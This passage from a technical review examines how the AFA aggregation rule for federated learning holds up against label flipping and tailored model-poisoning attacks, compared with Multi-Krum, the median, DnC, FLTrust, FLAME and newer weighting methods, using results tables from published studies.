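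They ran each combination under four conditions. In one, all the clients were honest. In each of the others, 30% of the clients were bad in one of the ways described earlier (random errors, label flipping or noisy data). The label flippers set all their labels to zero. The clients with noisy data had images with random noise in every pixel, or emails with 30% of the keyword entries reversed.

Label flipping caused Multi-Krum and the median the most trouble. The table gives the percentage of test images that the trained model got wrong:

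| Aggregation rule | MNIST, 10 clients | MNIST, 100 clients | CIFAR-10, 10 clients | CIFAR-10, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFA | 2.96 | 3.98 | 33.14 | 37.42 |
| FA | 8.48 | 90.20 | 72.75 | 80.21 |
| Multi-Krum | 78.98 | 4.62 | 58.33 | 77.54 |
| Median | 11.55 | 7.32 | 43.99 | 63.87 |

In all four columns, AFA's error was less than two points higher than with honest clients only. On MNIST with 10 clients, Multi-Krum and the median did worse than FA, which has no defence. But Multi-Krum's 78.98% error is not typical. Its error had a standard deviation of 23 points across the ten splits, and with 100 clients it was only 4.62%.

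The CIFAR-10 figures for Multi-Krum need similar caution, because its error was already 53.34% with 10 honest clients and 77.65% with 100. Label flipping raised its error by five points in the smaller group and not at all in the larger one, so Multi-Krum's problem was poor training more than weak protection. This may partly be due to the number of updates it averaged, which Muñoz-González and colleagues don't report. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) tested label flipping on CIFAR-10 with 5 bad clients out of 30. Multi-Krum reached 84.7% accuracy averaging 20 updates and 82.3% averaging five, while Krum, which keeps one, reached 76.1%.

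There were 32 comparisons with each rival across all datasets, conditions and group sizes. At the 5% significance level, AFA beat Multi-Krum in 25 and lost in 1, and beat the median in 20 and lost in 2. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 32, so it cannot explain AFA's lead. But these counts don't reflect the size of the differences, and eight of the 32 comparisons had no bad clients.

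The median did best on Fashion-MNIST. With 10 honest clients, its error was 12.68%, compared with 14.72% for AFA. AFA also did slightly worse than FA when all 10 clients were honest. On CIFAR-10, its error was 31.94%, compared with 30.11% for FA. This would be consistent with the filter discarding some honest updates. The difference between AFA and FA disappeared with 100 honest clients.

### What the 2019 experiments left out

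Every client held the same amount of data, so the experiments did not test one of AFA's main selling points, that it accounts for how much data each client has. The data was also split at random and was therefore IID, which is the easiest case for a filter that removes updates unlike the rest.

None of the bad clients in the experiments adapted their behaviour to the aggregation rule. Muñoz-González and colleagues cite attacks from 2019 that had already defeated Krum and the median this way, but they did not try them on AFA. They acknowledge that AFA, like its rivals, could be vulnerable to subtler attacks. They leave to future research both targeted attacks, which make the model misclassify particular inputs, and backdoors, which make it misclassify any input carrying a trigger the attacker chose. They do not list equal data shares or IID data among the limitations.

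### Attacks tailored to the rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr supplied the missing test in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2021. Their attacks keep harmful updates within the spread of the honest ones, so a filter cannot easily remove the harmful updates without removing honest ones too.

They tested seven robust rules, including AFA, with 20% of the clients malicious. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, and FEMNIST, which contains handwriting from 3,400 people. Each FEMNIST client holds one person's writing, so the data are not IID. They trained both AlexNet and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10.

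The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost. The first number in each cell is for attackers who knew the aggregation rule and tailored their updates to it. The second is for the most damaging of three attacks that don't require knowing the rule. In both cases the attackers could see the honest clients' updates.

| Data | AFA | Multi-Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.5 / 2.2 | 18.6 / 16.3 | 4.4 / 3.6 |
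| Purchase | 3.4 / 1.4 | 21.4 / 20.4 | 11.0 / 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 47.0 / 31.5 | 36.8 / 30.8 | 40.9 / 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 42.3 / 21.9 | 32.5 / 32.0 | 34.5 / 34.4 |
| FEMNIST | 77.0 / 74.4 | 78.8 / 79.5 | 30.2 / 26.7 |

On MNIST and Purchase, AFA lost less accuracy than any of the other six rules when attackers knew the rule and tailored their attacks to it. On CIFAR-10 it lost 42 points, more than Multi-Krum or the median. Muñoz-González and colleagues had also trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, but they tested label flipping, which raised AFA's error by less than two points even though a larger share of the clients, 30%, were attackers.

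On FEMNIST, AFA's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 7.6% under attack, while the median's fell from 77.1% to 46.9%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that attacks generally do more damage as clients' data become less alike. AFA and Multi-Krum are especially vulnerable because both average the updates they accept, so any bad update they accept goes into the average unaltered.

Keeping the aggregation rule secret helped AFA on CIFAR-10, where it roughly halved the loss of accuracy with VGG-11, but made little difference on FEMNIST. Even attackers who knew neither the rule nor the honest clients' updates reduced AFA's accuracy on FEMNIST by 74.0 points.

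Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also ran CIFAR-10 with only 10 of the 50 clients taking part in each round. With AlexNet, attackers who did not know the rule lowered accuracy by 3.8 points under AFA, compared with 17.2 under Multi-Krum and 20.3 under the median. But tailored attacks lowered it by 41.4 points under AFA, about twice as much as under either of the others.

These results may not carry over exactly to AFA as Muñoz-González and colleagues designed it. In the 2021 test, clients sent gradients, whereas AFA's clients send full sets of parameters. Cosine similarity behaves differently on the two. Suppose the current model is (10, 0), and two clients change it by (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The changes have a similarity of 0, but the resulting models, (10.1, 0) and (10, 0.1), have a similarity of 0.99995. AFA's cut-off adjusts to the spread of the similarities, so it isn't obvious whether sending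 gradients or parameters would be safer.

It is also unclear whether the server could block clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's description of AFA covers the filter and the fall in a client's weight when the server discards its update, but does not mention blocking. Blocking would probably not have changed the worst results much, because the attacks that produced them were designed to pass the filter.

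The same paper proposed a defence called divide-and-conquer (DnC). The server finds the direction in which the clients' gradients vary most and removes the gradients that lie farthest along it. To save computation, it does this on a random selection of the parameters. Against an attack designed for DnC, the defence lost 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and 1.9 on MNIST. On FEMNIST, it lost up to 79.3 points when attackers could see the honest gradients, but no more than 12.7 when they could not. DnC was far better than AFA on CIFAR-10 and only slightly better on MNIST, and neither protected FEMNIST against the best-informed attackers. Unlike AFA, DnC needs an estimate of the number of malicious clients.

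### Whether such attacks are realistic

A year later, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two colleagues at Google questioned the assumptions behind this kind of test in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022). The paper points out that Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations. An attacker would need 250 million devices to control a quarter of them.

They therefore tried much smaller shares of compromised clients. With plain averaging on FEMNIST, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of the clients poisoned their training data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% sent manipulated updates. With robust rules and 1% of the clients compromised, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings.

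This is consistent with the proof that one client can set a weighted average to any value it chooses. In a very large system the server picks only some of the clients each round, and a compromised client can act only when it is picked. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and the server picks 50, for example, about one round in 200 will include a compromised client. A ten-point loss from so few clients is still serious, and it weakens the claim of Shejwalkar and colleagues that plain averaging is highly robust in practice.

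Their case for simple defences is stronger. Norm-bounding, which shortens any update longer than a fixed limit, protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did. It would also make up for AFA's failure to check the length of updates. In the earlier example, the bad update (0, 4) escaped the filter. If clients sent changes to the model and the server limited each change to a length of 1, that update would become (0, 1), which the filter catches.

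Another simple measure is to limit how much data each client can contribute, which Shejwalkar and colleagues found highly effective against data poisoning. Such a limit is relevant to AFA because AFA gives more weight to clients with more data.

AFA was not among the defences they considered. For small groups of organisations, such as banks or hospitals, they argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make manipulated updates unlikely. But a contract doesn't prevent software faults, and one faulty hospital in a group of ten is 10% of the clients. AFA did well against crude faults like these in 2019, so it can still be useful in small groups even if tailored attacks are rare.

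### AFA in surveys and current benchmarks

In their survey, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues list AFA among robust aggregation operators, alongside the median and Multi-Krum. They have a separate category, anomaly detection, for methods that identify adversarial clients and remove them from the average. AFA would fit there too, and they note that some defences belong to more than one category. They did not include AFA in their experiments.

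More recent comparisons also omit AFA. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced FLPoison, a benchmark that combines 15 attacks with 17 defences in 2,040 settings, but AFA isn't one of the defences. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library and lists its aggregation rules, which include Multi-Krum and the median but not AFA. Readers therefore have to infer how AFA compares with current defences from how similar methods perform.

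The table gives average accuracy in FLPoison under attacks that manipulate updates, across IID and non-IID data:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% |

FLTrust, the best of the later defences, uses cosine similarity as AFA does, but compares each client's update with one the server computes by training the model on its own small, clean dataset. The server ignores updates that point away from its own and rescales the rest to the length of its own. This removes two of AFA's weaknesses, since attackers cannot move the reference point or gain influence by sending longer updates. Unlike AFA, though, FLTrust needs clean data that resemble the clients' data.

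FLAME also combines cosine similarity with a limit on length. It groups updates that point in similar directions, shortens those that are longer than the median, and adds random noise to remove backdoors. Like Krum, it compares every pair of updates, so it becomes slow with many clients.

Non-IID data remain the main unsolved problem. On MNIST, the median's average accuracy under these attacks was about 89% with IID data and 56% with non-IID data, while FLTrust's fell only from 94% to 90%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defences are available for non-IID data. AFA is unlikely to be an exception, given Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's results on FEMNIST.

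The library by González and colleagues includes methods that make the updates more alike before the server applies an aggregation rule, for example by mixing each update with its nearest neighbours. A server could do the same before running AFA's filter, but this would mix some of the bad updates into the honest ones and make AFA's decisions about individual clients harder to interpret.

### Inferring honesty and learning weights

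Some newer methods also estimate how much to trust each client, but do so differently from AFA's reliability score. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025) use only the current round to estimate the probability that each client is honest. The server starts with the plain average and assigns lower probabilities to clients whose updates are farther from it. It then recalculates the average using these probabilities as weights, and repeats the process until the numbers settle.

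AFA, by contrast, either keeps or discards each update. The method of Karakulev and colleagues also keeps no record of clients, so a client cannot build up a good reputation and then exploit it. But the proof by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi about defences without a memory therefore applies to this method.

They tested the Bayesian method with 20 clients. When 40% of them reversed the direction of their updates on CIFAR-10, the model reached 88% accuracy with either the Bayesian method or Multi-Krum, and about 65% with the median. Unlike the Bayesian method, Multi-Krum needed the number of updates to keep as an input. The Bayesian method did equally well when up to 45% of the clients switched between honest and malicious behaviour. The comparison did not include AFA. It also left out attacks tailored to the defence, which proved hardest for AFA, so the results don't show how well the Bayesian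 method withstands them.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) propose learning the clients' weights along with the model. In each round, the server looks for the weights that would most reduce the clients' combined error after the next update. It gives weight to only a limited number of clients and caps each client's weight.

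They argue that existing robust methods give equal weight to all the clients that remain after filtering. AFA doesn't weight clients equally, but their concern still applies to it. Suppose only one hospital in a group has many patients with a rare disease. Equal weights may give the model too little information about that disease, and AFA could make this worse by judging the hospital's updates to be bad. With learned weights, the hospital's weight can rise if its data help to reduce the overall error.

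Parsa and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than existing methods under five types of attack, especially when data differed greatly between clients and many clients were malicious. Unlike AFA, it requires the server to decide in advance how many clients may receive weight, and to exchange messages with the clients twice for every model update. Parsa and colleagues found that faster learning made up for some or all of the extra communication.
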